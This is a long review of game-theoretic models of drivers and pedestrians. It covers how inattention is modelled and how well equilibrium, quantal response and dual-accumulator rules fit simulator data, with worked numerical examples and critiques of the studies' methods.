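Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, wanted an automated car to work out whether the human driver near it was paying attention. They recorded people driving in a simulator and estimated how much weight drivers give to speed, lane position and distance from other cars. They did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's actions the reward they seem to pursue. To model a distracted driver, they then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand, rather than estimating it from the behaviour of distracted people.

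To keep the calculation manageable, Sadigh and colleagues assume that the human already knows what the automated car will do over the next few moments and chooses the best response. Their distracted driver therefore knows exactly where the other car is about to go, which is more than a real attentive driver knows, and is distracted only in the sense of caring less about hitting it.

In a mixed equilibrium, a lower collision cost for the driver would change only the pedestrian's behaviour, just as hurry and fear changed only the other player's. If the cost fell from 99 seconds to 19, pedestrians would step out in front of distracted drivers 25% of the time instead of 5%. Sadigh and colleagues' model avoids this result because the human only responds to the automated car's plan, so neither has to make the other indifferent.

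A car that stays in its lane reveals little about whether the driver next to it is attentive, since attentive and distracted drivers both carry straight on. If the car nudges towards their lane, attentive and distracted drivers may react differently. Suppose 90% of attentive drivers would brake, but only 30% of distracted ones would. If the car's software starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, seeing the driver brake raises it to 75%, and seeing them carry on lowers it to 12.5%. The software looks for movements that should reduce this uncertainty, while also taking account of collisions and the car's progress. In three test situations, the car nudged into the human driver's lane, braked in front of them and inched into a junction.

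Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in these situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some drives they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a phone. On average, the software gave a probability of 0.66 that a driver was attentive when the driver was attentive, and 0.34 when the driver was on the phone. These averages include drives in which the software only observed the driver, and its estimates were better for both groups when it probed. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from the automated car when it nudged in or braked, and slowed down when it inched into the junction. When drivers were on the phone, the automated car returned to its lane or backed out of the junction.

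The method clearly works to some extent, but it was tested on only eight people. Sadigh and colleagues report test statistics above 1,000, which are hardly possible with so few people unless each moment of a drive counts as a separate observation. The result also doesn't show that people on the phone care less about crashing. The software can classify drivers correctly using a model in which distracted people react less, whatever the reason. The instructions also mixed two causes, because the phone took people's eyes off the road and people were asked to avoid collisions only in the attentive drives.

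In a longer paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the same group (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) again treat attention as a parameter of the driver's utility, along with driving style, and report that probing also made the automated car more efficient. Later work has mostly moved to other hidden properties. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, note that the original method is slow even for one person, because it has to optimise the human's actions inside the optimisation of the robot's. They instead trained a network to predict people's movements, which let a robot probe tens of simulated walkers at once. Probing reduced the error in the robot's estimates by 29% on average compared with only watching. But they estimated personality, which they could assume to be constant during an encounter. A driver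 can look up from a phone at any moment, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant state is a limitation of their method.

Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, use a single index for aggression and inattention, which runs from 0 for a cautious or attentive driver to 1 for an aggressive or inattentive one. A driver who wants to change lanes takes the gap to the car behind in the other lane and subtracts the space needed for the manoeuvre and the distance by which that car will close in over a prediction time. The prediction time gets shorter as the index rises. If the other car is 50 metres behind and 30 km/h faster, a prediction time of 5 seconds leaves about 8 metres of the gap and a prediction time of 1 second leaves about 42 metres, before subtracting the space for the manoeuvre. The driver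 with the shorter prediction time is therefore much more likely to pull out.

Yoo and Langari know that aggression and inattention differ, but they argue that inattention can be seen as a kind of aggression without a purpose, since both kinds of driver may pull into a gap that is too small. The comparison fails when another car nudges in. Sadigh and colleagues expect an attentive, aggressive driver to speed up and a distracted one to hold their speed, but a model with a single index for both traits would have to make the two drivers behave alike.

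The test against real traffic was also weak. Yoo and Langari made what they call a qualitative comparison between their simulation and the 100-Car study, which filmed the drivers of 100 cars for over a year and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near crashes. The simulation produced 1 crash and 12 near crashes with attentive drivers, and 2 crashes and 26 near crashes with inattentive ones. They set the index to 0.75 for the inattentive drivers, and a different value could have produced a different ratio.

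### A driver who can't tell the options apart

Inattention might instead weaken the link between what a driver wants and what the driver does. Zhang, Nadendla and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Mitigation of Agent Inattention in Drivers with Open-Quantum Cognition Models*, study a game between a driver and the assistance system in the driver's own car. The road is either safe or dangerous, and neither player knows which. The system can sound an alert or stay silent, and the driver can continue or stop. If the driver knew the state of the road, the probability of choosing an action with utility *u* would be

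*u*^λ / (sum of *u*^λ over all actions).

The exponent λ measures how well the driver tells the actions apart. If λ is very large, the driver almost always takes the best action. If it is zero, every *u*^λ equals 1, and the driver is equally likely to choose any action. λ is related to the precision parameter in quantal response equilibrium.

The formula works only if no utility is negative, so the crossing game needs a constant added to its payoffs. With 100 added, the driver gets 1 for going and 96 for waiting if the pedestrian goes, and 100 for going and 95 for waiting if the pedestrian waits.

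| Exponent | Driver goes when the pedestrian goes | Driver goes when the pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 | 1% | 51% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 63% |

This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a driver on the phone. As the exponent falls, the modelled driver first stops responding to small differences, such as 100 against 95, and only later to the difference between a collision and a short delay. The driver would therefore stop at random for pedestrians who are standing still long before hitting anyone. A real driver who looks at a phone tends to carry on as before, which is safe on an empty road but dangerous when somebody steps out.

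Raising the added constant from 100 to 200 also increases how often a driver with an exponent of 1 goes in front of a crossing pedestrian, from 1% of the time to 34%. Moving the zero point of utility therefore changes how attentive the modelled driver is.

Zhang and colleagues put the exponent into a model borrowed from quantum physics, in which the driver's inclination swings between the options before it settles. A second parameter, α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it settles, and they interpret this as attentiveness too. Their formula for the probability that the driver finally continues can be rearranged as

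*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × ½, where *w* = α² / (α² + 4(1 − α)²)

and *r* is the probability given by the exponent rule, averaged over what the driver believes about the road. The driver thus behaves like someone who follows the exponent rule with probability *w* and otherwise tosses a coin. For α = 0.8, the coin decides 20% of the time, and for α = 0.2 more than 98%. The fits of Sequential Chicken contained a similar share of random moves, without any quantum physics. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model with invented utilities and don't compare it with human drivers.

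They took the setting and the idea of an exponent from Lutes and colleagues, whose driver still maximises utility. Applying an exponent to the total utility of each action would not change this driver's choice until the exponent reached zero and all actions had equal utility, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power leaves the largest one largest.

### A driver whose attention others have to guess

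A pedestrian who wants to cross needs to know how likely a driver is to be distracted, but not why. Bitar and colleagues build their lane-changing game around this uncertainty about whether a driver is attentive. In their simulated traffic, a driver on the main lane has a 75% chance of being attentive. Half of the distracted drivers don't notice another driver's request to join the lane, and the other half can respond to it. If the other car then moves in, all distracted drivers ignore it for 5 to 8 seconds before they react.

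The joining driver starts from the 0.75 and looks for signs. Attentive drivers make eye contact with probability 0.9 and distracted ones with probability 0.05. Bayes' theorem gives the new belief after eye contact:

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.98.

Without eye contact, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95:

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.24.

In the crossing game, the same numbers would change the pedestrian's better choice if attentive drivers always stopped for someone who steps out and distracted ones never did. Without any sign of the driver's attention, the probability that the driver goes, *q*, is 25%, and by the earlier formula, 4 − 100*q*, going is worse for the pedestrian than waiting by 21 seconds. Eye contact lowers *q* to 1.8%, which makes going better by about 2 seconds. If the pedestrian tries to make eye contact and fails, going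 is worse by 72 seconds.

Whether the pedestrian should cross after eye contact depends heavily on how often a distracted driver seems to return a look. If this happened more than about 11% of the time, rather than the assumed 5%, the pedestrian should stay on the kerb. Bitar and colleagues didn't measure these probabilities, and they made explicit signals such as eye contact more frequent than in real traffic to make the effect easier to see.

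Changes in speed are another sign of attention. In the simulation, attentive drivers hold a steady speed only 5% of the time and distracted drivers 55%. A steady speed therefore lowers the belief that a driver is attentive from 75% to 21%, slightly more than a lack of eye contact does. Either braking or speeding up raises it to about 86%, since a driver who does either has probably seen the other car.

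Speeding up is still a bad sign because of another hidden property, which is whether the driver is punitive. Punitive drivers tailgate anyone who joins ahead of them without their consent. They make up 40% of drivers in the simulation, but the probability that a driver is punitive rises to 52% if the driver speeds up and falls to 27% if the driver brakes. Tailgating makes the punitive driver worse off too, because the payoffs include only comfort, following distance and speed, not satisfaction from revenge. Punitive drivers tailgate only because the model defines their type that way. In psychological games, by contrast, the payoffs include a reciprocity term, so hurting an unkind player raises one's own utility.

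Bitar and colleagues simulated 300,000 meetings for each of six conditions. In half of them, the drivers knew each other's preferences, but not each other's attention or temper. In the other half, each driver assumed the other was like themselves. A near miss is a meeting in which one car comes within half a second of the other.

| Preferences | Communication | Near misses | Crashes | Main-lane driver's payoff | Joining driver's payoff |
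|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | 0.44% | 0% | −0.751 | −0.511 |
| Known | Joining driver always signals | 0.14% | 0% | −0.724 | −0.492 |
| Known | Joining driver may force a merge | 0.08% | 0% | −0.758 | −0.403 |
| Unknown | None | 0.63% | 0.07% | −1.059 | −0.761 |
| Unknown | Joining driver always signals | 0.43% | 0.04% | −0.952 | −0.654 |
| Unknown | Joining driver may force a merge | 0.19% | 0.01% | −0.809 | −0.435 |

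Communication made the simulated encounters safer, especially when the joining driver had the option to merge without a signal. The joining driver also did best with this option. The main-lane driver did slightly worse with it when preferences were known, but better when they were unknown, partly because there were fewer crashes.

It's hard to tell how much of this comes from knowing whether the other driver is attentive, because the signals always revealed attention and temper together. The option to force a merge also came with an earlier chance to make eye contact and removed the main-lane driver's chance to block. In the group's previous model, *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (2024), the main-lane driver always moved first.

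Bitar and colleagues represent inattention in two ways. The joining driver has a belief about the other driver's attention and updates it with each sign of how attentive that driver is. The distracted driver has ordinary preferences but fails to react for a few seconds, and doesn't know their own level of attention. A hidden type describes an observer's uncertainty about the driver, so it can be combined with any account of the driver's own mental processes.

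Michieli and Badia treat a driver's absent-mindedness as a longer reaction time, which a pedestrian may misjudge. In their simulation, a driver takes 0.8 seconds to react, plus a random delay that averages 0.2 seconds but is occasionally much longer. The pedestrian expected a faster reaction than the driver's in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% of cases ended in an accident. The 3% is consistent with a pedestrian who allows 1.5 seconds for the driver to react, which is the worst case elsewhere in their paper. A pedestrian who allowed only the average of 1 second would underestimate the reaction time in 37% of cases.

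### A driver who looked away

A driver who looks at a screen has no up-to-date information about the road. We can use the crossing game to calculate what looking at the road would be worth. Let *p* again be the probability that the pedestrian goes. A driver who keeps going without looking loses 99*p* seconds on average. A driver who looks can wait when the pedestrian goes and drive on otherwise, and so loses only 4*p* seconds on average. As long as *p* is at most 5%, looking is worth 95*p* seconds, which is 4.75 seconds on a street where 5% of pedestrians step out and 0.95 seconds where 1% do. A driver who would accept 1.5 seconds of delay to read a message now looks at the road on the first street and at the phone on the second.

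This driver prefers to look at the phone but does not want to hit anyone. While looking at it, the driver goes in front of a pedestrian because they do not know the pedestrian is there.

Estimating such a model is difficult because nobody can record what a driver sees. In *I See What You See*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017) tried to infer it from glances and steering. Seventeen people drove on a public motorway at 80 to 110 km/h with cruise control on, so they only had to keep the car in its lane. At times they also had to copy 30 digits from either a head-up display near the line of sight, a screen in the instrument panel or the navigation screen in the middle of the car, which took about 40 seconds. An infrared camera tracked their eyes.

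In the model, the driver estimates the car's position in the lane. Looking at the road gives a fairly precise measurement. While the driver looks at a display, the estimate grows less certain, until the risk of drifting outweighs the benefit of typing another digit. Schmitt and colleagues estimated the drivers' preferences and how much of the lane they could still see while looking at each display.

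A simpler version, which assumed that drivers see nothing of the lane when they look away, predicted shorter glances at the head-up display and instrument panel than drivers actually made. Allowing for some sight of the lane reduced the mismatch between predicted and observed glance lengths from 0.55 to 0.25, where zero is a perfect match. It didn't improve predictions of the car's movements, which also depend on other things, such as traffic in the next lane. The better glance predictions suggest that people time their glances according to what they can still see from the corner of the eye. However, the drivers had taken at least two safety training courses and agreed not to endanger anyone, and the model includes no other player.

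When a driver who is watching the road steers slightly wrong, the estimation cannot tell whether the cause is an imprecise view of the lane or randomness in the choice of steering angle. Both look the same in the data, so Schmitt and colleagues had to fix the precision of road glances in advance. They could separate the two for glances at the displays, because looking away increases uncertainty about the lane but not randomness in the choice of steering angle.

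*Driver Distraction in Microsimulation of a Mid-Block Pedestrian Crossing* (Michaud, 2018) models drivers' glances in a setting closer to the crossing game. The simulation draws periods of distraction, and the times between them, from eye-glance data recorded in ordinary driving. It also includes errors of perception, objects that block the view and reaction times. Leaving out any one of these significantly changed the rate of conflicts between cars and pedestrians. Many traffic simulators leave out distraction and program their drivers to avoid collisions, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous a crossing is.

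We can't tell from a recorded distribution of glances whether drivers look up because a crossing is ahead. If a simulation draws glances without regard to the scene, its drivers are as likely to be on the phone at a busy crossing as on an empty road, whereas drivers who weigh the value of looking would adjust to the scene. *Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) addresses differences between drivers with a method for inferring each one's attention strategy and hidden states of distraction.

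### Raising the stakes or wearing a bright coat

An indifferent driver and an unseeing one can behave the same way in one situation and differently in another. In the crossing game, a driver with the full collision penalty of 99 seconds should go only if the pedestrian's probability of going is below 5%. If a pedestrian leans forward at the kerb, and anyone who looks can see a 20% chance that they will step out, an attentive driver waits.

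Another driver sees the pedestrian just as well but gives collisions only a fifth of their full weight. The limit for this driver is 24%, so the driver goes. A driver who gives collisions their full weight but hasn't noticed anybody also goes, believing that the chance of someone stepping out is 2%, as on any stretch of road.

If the cost of a collision doubles, the indifferent driver's limit falls to 12% and that driver waits. The unseeing driver's limit falls to 2.5%, which is still above 2%, so that driver goes. If the cost stays the same but the pedestrian wears a bright coat, the unseeing driver now notices them and waits. The indifferent driver still goes, having already seen the pedestrian without the coat.

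| Situation | Sees the pedestrian, minds collisions less | Hasn't seen the pedestrian | Exponent of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | goes | goes | goes half the time |
| Collision cost doubled | waits | goes | goes half the time |
| Pedestrian easier to see | goes | waits | goes half the time |

A large enough increase in the collision cost would also make a driver who fails to see pedestrians wait, but that driver would then wait at every kerb, even when no pedestrian was there. The response to visibility is therefore the better test. A horn should have the same effect as the bright coat, since it alerts a driver who hasn't noticed the other road user but adds nothing for one who is already watching.

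Researchers could run such a test in a simulator with eye tracking, varying the penalty for a collision and the visibility of the pedestrian separately. If they told drivers beforehand that the penalty had doubled, looking at the road would become more valuable. Where 1% of pedestrians step out, the value of looking would rise from 0.95 to 1.94 seconds, enough for the driver with the 1.5-second message to put the phone away. The higher penalty would then reduce collisions even if every collision happened because the driver failed to see the pedestrian. To avoid this, researchers could make the penalty depend on something that drivers can notice only by looking at the pedestrian, such as the colour of a bag.

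A preference can also lead to a failure to perceive. For a driver who treats a collision as only a fifth as bad as it is, looking at that quieter street is worth only 0.16 seconds, so almost any message is more attractive. This driver chooses to look less and then hits someone they didn't see. A modeller who sees only the collision could attribute it to either the preference or the failure to perceive, but a record of the driver's eye movements would show that the choice to look less came first.

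Neither Sadigh and colleagues nor Schmitt and colleagues varied the stakes or the visibility of a hazard, so their data can't show whether inattention is a preference, a belief or a failure to perceive. For people on a phone, a failure to perceive is still the more plausible account, because it explains why glance lengths depend on where the screen is, which a lower collision weight alone does not.

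The difference affects how an automated car should respond to such a driver. The car can nudge further into the lane if the driver sees everything but minds collisions less, because at some point even this driver will find the danger too great, but if the driver is looking at a phone, nudging further only makes a crash more likely. The car in the user study correctly withdrew when people seemed distracted, even though its model treated them as indifferent to collisions.

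### Pedestrians who don't look

In all of these models, only drivers are inattentive. Michieli and Badia mention a proposal for connected vehicles to alert distracted pedestrians, but the pedestrian in their games always watches the road. There is no obvious reason to leave out pedestrian inattention, since phones distract pedestrians too. No fitted models are available, but the crossing game can at least give an idea of its consequences.

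Suppose 3% of pedestrians step out without looking, and drivers know this share but can't tell which pedestrians they are. In the mixed equilibrium, pedestrians as a whole still go 5% of the time, so the attentive ones go only about 2% of the time. If the share rises to 10%, no mixed equilibrium remains. Drivers always wait, and attentive pedestrians always go because they can rely on drivers waiting.

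Pedestrians can gain an advantage by not looking, provided the driver notices. A pedestrian who stares at a phone while walking towards the kerb gives the driver reason to think that waiting is the only safe choice. Bitar and colleagues suggest that future models should include road users who pretend to be inattentive. A pedestrian who is pretending would want to avoid eye contact, whereas one who is unsure about the driver wants to make it.

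The advantage disappears if the driver may be distracted too. If 10% of pedestrians and 25% of drivers go without looking, attentive people on both sides should always wait. Both players then wait in two-thirds of meetings, and 2.5% of meetings end in a collision, compared with 0.2% in the original mixed equilibrium. All of these collisions are between two people who weren't looking, so more caution among attentive people wouldn't prevent them.

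## Do road users act on their payoffs as equilibrium theory says?

Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing game becomes more afraid of being hit, so a collision counts as a loss of 199 seconds instead of 99. In the mixed equilibrium, this fear changes only the other player's behaviour, just as hurry did. The driver goes 4/200 = 2% of the time instead of 4%, and the pedestrian still goes 5% of the time.

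People in experiments often don't play as equilibrium theory says, even in games much simpler than those between road users. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is mixed, so raising one player's prize for winning with heads should change only the opponent's choices. In experiments, however, the player with the bigger prize also shows heads more often. *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019) reviews this and similar findings. Several theories of choice allow for this effect, and modellers have begun to apply them to road users.

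### Choosing the better action more often

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In its usual version, called logit, a player chooses an action with probability

e^(λ × its expected payoff) / (sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all actions).

The precision parameter λ sets how reliably the player picks the better action. At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely. With payoffs in seconds and λ = 0.03 per second, an advantage of 1 second raises the odds of choosing an action by 3%, and an advantage of 100 seconds multiplies them by 20. Adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' exponent rule for inattentive drivers. Doubling all payoffs changes the probabilities unless λ is halved.

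It is an equilibrium because each player responds to how often the other really goes, mistakes included. In the crossing game, going is better than waiting by 4 − 100*q* seconds for the pedestrian and by 5 − 100*p* seconds for the driver, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(4 − 100*q*))) and *q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(5 − 100*p*))).

One can solve these equations by guessing and correcting. Take λ = 0.03 and guess that the driver goes half the time. The pedestrian then goes 20% of the time. A driver facing such a pedestrian goes 39% of the time, which raises the pedestrian's rate to 26%, which lowers the driver's to 35%, and so on. The values settle at 30% for the pedestrian and 32% for the driver. Repeating this with the more frightened pedestrian gives a very different result from the mixed equilibrium:

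| Rule | Pedestrian's collision cost | Pedestrian goes | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 99 s | 5% | 4% |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 199 s | 5% | 2% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.03 | 99 s | 30% | 32% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.03 | 199 s | 5% | 50% |

Now the frightened pedestrian stays on the kerb, and the driver takes advantage of it. (A precision of 0.03 is too low for real traffic, since nearly one meeting in ten would end in a collision at the lower cost, but it makes the effect easy to see.)

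When researchers fit a fear term to data, their choice of rule can determine whose fear seems to have changed. Suppose people behave as in the last two rows, and an observer visits one crossing with ordinary pedestrians and another with frightened ones. The observer assumes a mixed equilibrium, in which the pedestrian's rate of going equals 5 / (driver's collision cost + 1). The pedestrians' rates, 30% at the first crossing and 5% at the second, then imply that the drivers' cost is about 16 seconds at the first and 91 at the second. The same method puts the pedestrians' own cost at about 12 seconds and 7. The observer would report that the drivers at the second crossing fear a collision far more and the pedestrians a little less, although the drivers are the same at both crossings and the pedestrians at the second are twice as afraid.

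Quantal response has a complication of its own in games like this one. At λ = 0.03 the equations have one solution, but at λ = 0.1 they have three:

| Solution at λ = 0.1 | Pedestrian goes, cost 99 s | Pedestrian goes, cost 199 s | Driver goes, cost 99 s | Driver goes, cost 199 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver usually has the road | 0.3% | almost 0% | 61% | 62% |
| Pedestrian usually has the road | 59% | 57% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
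| In between | 20% | 34% | 18% | 5% |

In the in-between solution, fear makes the pedestrian go *more* often. Repeated guessing and correcting moves away from this solution, so it is probably a poor description of people who adjust to each other. But a program that only searches for values satisfying both equations can find it, and a modeller who doesn't check could get a fear term with the wrong sign.

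### Thinking one or two steps ahead

Quantal response equilibrium is still demanding, because people have to know how often others make mistakes. Level-k reasoning, which came out of laboratory experiments in the 1990s, is less demanding. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and might choose at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

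In the crossing game, a level-1 pedestrian expects the driver to go half the time, so going is worse than waiting by 46 seconds and the pedestrian waits. A level-1 driver waits for the same reason. A level-2 player expects the other to wait, and therefore goes. When a level-2 player meets a level-1 player, the level-2 player goes first and the other waits. Two level-1 players both wait, while two level-2 players collide because each expects the other to wait.

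Fear of a collision has little effect here. A level-1 pedestrian waits if a collision means a loss of more than 7 seconds, so raising the loss from 99 to 199 makes no difference. A level-2 pedestrian doesn't expect a collision, however large the loss would be. Many people may not manage even level-1 reasoning. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half the participants couldn't find the best reply to computer opponents they knew to be choosing at random.

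### The dual-accumulator model

Golman and colleagues base their model on how people seem to deliberate. A player imagines the other player's actions one at a time and keeps a running total of how attractive each of their own actions is. The player also keeps totals of how attractive each of the other player's actions must look to that other player. These two sets of totals are the model's two accumulators.

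Write *A*ᵢ for the total of the player's own action *i* and *B*ⱼ for the total of the other's action *j*. All totals start at zero. Each step of deliberation has four parts:

1. The player imagines one of the other's actions. Action *j* comes to mind with probability e^(λ*B*ⱼ) divided by the sum of such terms over all the other's actions.
2. The player adds to each of their own totals what that action would earn: *A*ᵢ(*t*) = *A*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + own payoff from *i* against *j*.
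3. The player imagines one of their own actions, chosen by the same formula with *A* in place of *B*.
4. The player updates the other's totals: *B*ⱼ(*t*) = *B*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + other's payoff from *j* against *i*.

After a fixed number of steps, the player takes the action with the highest total. An extra term can make a conspicuous action come to mind more often.

Suppose the pedestrian first imagines the driver going. "Go" gets −99 and "wait" gets −3, so "go" is 96 behind. Each time the pedestrian imagines the driver waiting, "go" catches up by 4. It takes 24 such thoughts to make up for one imagined collision, or 49 if a collision has a payoff of −199. A person's fear therefore affects their own choice, and so does their hurry. The outcome also depends on how long the person thinks. After a single step, the pedestrian goes half the time, because they are equally likely to imagine the driver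 going or waiting first.

Golman and colleagues fitted the model to each participant's choices in a set of published laboratory games and tested it on games they had left out. It predicted choices in those games better than level-k reasoning, quantal response equilibrium and two other theories.

Kalantari and colleagues brought the model to the road and changed it in the process. Their players don't imagine one action at a time. They average over all the other's actions, weighted by probability, and gradually forget earlier totals:

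*V*ᵢ(*t*) = γ*V*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + (1 − γ) × (sum over *j* of *P*ⱼ(*t* − 1) × own payoff from *i* against *j*)

*P*ᵢ(*t*) = e^(λ*V*ᵢ(*t*)) / (sum of such terms over all own actions).

Here *V*ᵢ is the current value of action *i*, *P*ᵢ its probability, and γ the share of the old value that the player keeps. The same equations hold for the other player. The calculation stops when the probabilities change by less than 0.001 from one step to the next.

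These changes make the model very close to quantal response equilibrium. Once *V*ᵢ stops changing, it equals the expected payoff of action *i* by the first equation, and substituting this into the second equation gives the logit formula. The model also provides a path to the equilibrium and a way of choosing one when there are several. In the crossing game with λ = 0.03 and γ = 0.9, both players start at 50%, fall to 47% after one step and drift towards 30% and 32%. With λ = 0.1, they end up near the solution in which the driver usually goes first, because the driver loses slightly more by waiting and this difference grows with each step.

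### Thirty-two pairs in linked simulators

To compare the rules, Kalantari and colleagues connected two simulators at the University of Leeds. The driver sat in a real car body inside a projection dome on a moving platform. The pedestrian walked in a 9-by-4-metre room with the street projected on the walls and floor, and appeared to the driver as a cluster of 14 pink spheres. Each of the 32 pairs had 40 encounters, half at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one. Participants were told to imagine being late for an important meeting while still wanting to stay safe. Each knew the other was human, but they never saw each other.

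The published paper says that the car was 3 to 7 seconds away, but it also describes what people did at 2 seconds. According to Kalantari's thesis, a tone signalled the pedestrian to step up to the kerb when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds away. The step took about a second, so the models use arrival times of 2 to 6 seconds.

Nobody collided in the 1,279 recorded meetings. At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first whenever the car was at least 4 seconds away, and nine of them went first every time. At the unmarked crossing, only three pedestrians ever went first when the car was 2 seconds away, and three never went first. Social value orientation, measured with a questionnaire, had no clear effect on who went first, but pedestrians who were more altruistic than their driver took longer to set off.

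The researchers revised the payoff matrix by Wu and colleagues, then solved both the original and the revision with the mixed equilibrium and with the dual-accumulator model, which gave four models. The fifth was a logit formula with no second player, which uses the arrival time, the waiting time and the type of crossing to predict whether the pedestrian goes first. The errors below are root mean squared errors in the predicted probability that the pedestrian goes first, as given in Kalantari's thesis.

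| Payoffs | Rule | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mixed equilibrium | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 |
| Wu and colleagues | Dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 |
| Revised | Mixed equilibrium | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 |
| Revised | Dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 |
| None | Plain logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 |

The model combining the revised payoffs with the dual accumulator did best at both crossings. The paper reports that it reduced error by 70% at the zebra crossing and 67% at the unmarked one, compared with the model in the first row. The errors in the thesis give smaller but still large reductions of 66% and 59%. The plain logit formula came second, ahead of the remaining game models.

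### Priority that works backwards

In the table, the revised payoffs with the mixed equilibrium have an error of 0.568 at the unmarked crossing. That is worse than predicting 50% every time, which would give an error of at most 0.5.

This happens because the revised payoffs reward a driver for going first at the unmarked crossing and penalise the driver for doing so at the zebra crossing. In a mixed equilibrium, pedestrians must go more often where the driver has more to gain from going first. For example, with mid-range parameter values, a pedestrian in the model who needs 3 seconds to cross when a car is 2 seconds away goes first 80% of the time at the zebra crossing and 96% of the time at the unmarked one. For the same arrival and waiting times, the formulas give a higher rate at the unmarked crossing for every set of parameters that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, so fitting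 the parameters could not have made the model reproduce what people did.

Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users don't play the Nash equilibrium, but they tested only the mixed equilibrium. Their evidence against that one is strong. A convention that the person with priority goes first is also a Nash equilibrium, at least in the crossing game. It describes behaviour at the zebra crossing well at 4 seconds and above. It can't explain why so many pedestrians went first at the unmarked crossing when the car was further away, or why the same person sometimes went and sometimes waited in the same conditions.

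### Does the best model earn its parameters?

The winning model had the most parameters: five payoff parameters for each pair, plus λ and the rate of forgetting, which all pairs shared. That is a lot for 40 yes-or-no outcomes per pair. Kalantari and colleagues agree that accuracy alone can't show that one model is better. They report two measures that penalize extra parameters, and their model does best on both.

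The winning model's lead is very small on the Bayesian information criterion, though. Lower scores are better on both criteria, and this one adds about 7 points per parameter with this many observations. Compared with the plain logit formula, the winning model's better fit lowers the score by 247 points, but its 34 extra parameters raise it by 243, leaving a lead of 4 points. The Akaike information criterion adds only 2 points per parameter, and the winning model is clearly ahead on it, with 706 against 885 for the logit formula.

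The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap between the two rules. With the revised payoffs, the mixed equilibrium had 160 parameters and did far worse than the other rule. That count somewhat overstates its flexibility, because the researchers had to restrict the parameters to narrow ranges to keep its probabilities between 0 and 1. Kalantari and colleagues also doubt that another payoff matrix could make the mixed equilibrium work, since the rate at which each player chooses an action would still depend only on the other player's payoffs. The result for priority supports this doubt.

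The researchers fitted each pair separately because people differed so much, and they fitted the logit formula the same way. But they calculated the errors on the same meetings they had used for fitting. The table therefore shows how well each model can describe these 32 pairs, but gives little evidence of how well it would predict a new pair. Some of the payoff parameters were also correlated, which makes their separate values hard to trust.

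The dual-accumulator model, unlike the logit formula, predicts that the number of steps it takes to settle should be related to how long people take to decide. In 823 meetings, Kalantari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between this number and the time pedestrians took to set off. The paper's abstract says that the model can predict which interactions take longest to resolve, but this correlation is weak evidence for that. Most pedestrians set off within 1 to 2 seconds, and the model did poorly in this range. In one meeting, the model took 895 steps to reach the wrong outcome, while the real pedestrian set off after 1.2 seconds. Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the car in the model doesn't come any closer while the players deliberate.

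### Bounded rationality in recent road games

Most of the newest models assume that road users make mistakes, but they differ on which kind. *EvoQRE* (2026) replaces Nash equilibrium with quantal response in a traffic simulation for testing automated vehicles. It argues that drivers depart from the best action because of lasting limits on how people process information, so a simulation shouldn't treat these departures as mere errors.

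*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) uses quantal response in a game with a first mover. A driver who wants to cut in uses the logit formula to work out how likely the other driver is to yield, then chooses accordingly. If the pedestrian moves first in the crossing game and λ is 0.03, the pedestrian goes 49% of the time when a collision counts as a loss of 99 seconds for them and 44% when it counts as a loss of 199. In both cases, a driver who sees the pedestrian step out goes anyway 5% of the time. Moving in turn also removes the problem of several solutions, because the second mover no longer has to guess what the first will do.

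In Lian and colleagues' left-turn game, the precision parameter depends on how far a driver is from the point where the paths cross, and a neural network learns a separate value for each distance. They argue that drivers' rationality depends on how much danger they sense and on what the other driver does. In the simulation, however, each driver's acceleration is a blend of the most likely action and the average over all actions, rather than a random choice. The most likely action gets a weight of 100% within 1 metre of the conflict point and 37% at 11 metres. A driver who is far away and torn between braking and accelerating therefore holds their speed. Real drivers who misjudge a gap brake or accelerate, and the blend removes these mistakes from the simulation.

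Dang (2026), in *Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning*, combines level-k reasoning with a precision parameter, using a framework that Dang and colleagues published in 2025. An automated car and a pedestrian each reason at level 0, 1 or 2, and a level-0 player treats the other as a stationary obstacle. Neither can see the other's level or precision, so the car's software starts with a guess about the pedestrian's and updates it every 0.8 seconds from what the pedestrian does.

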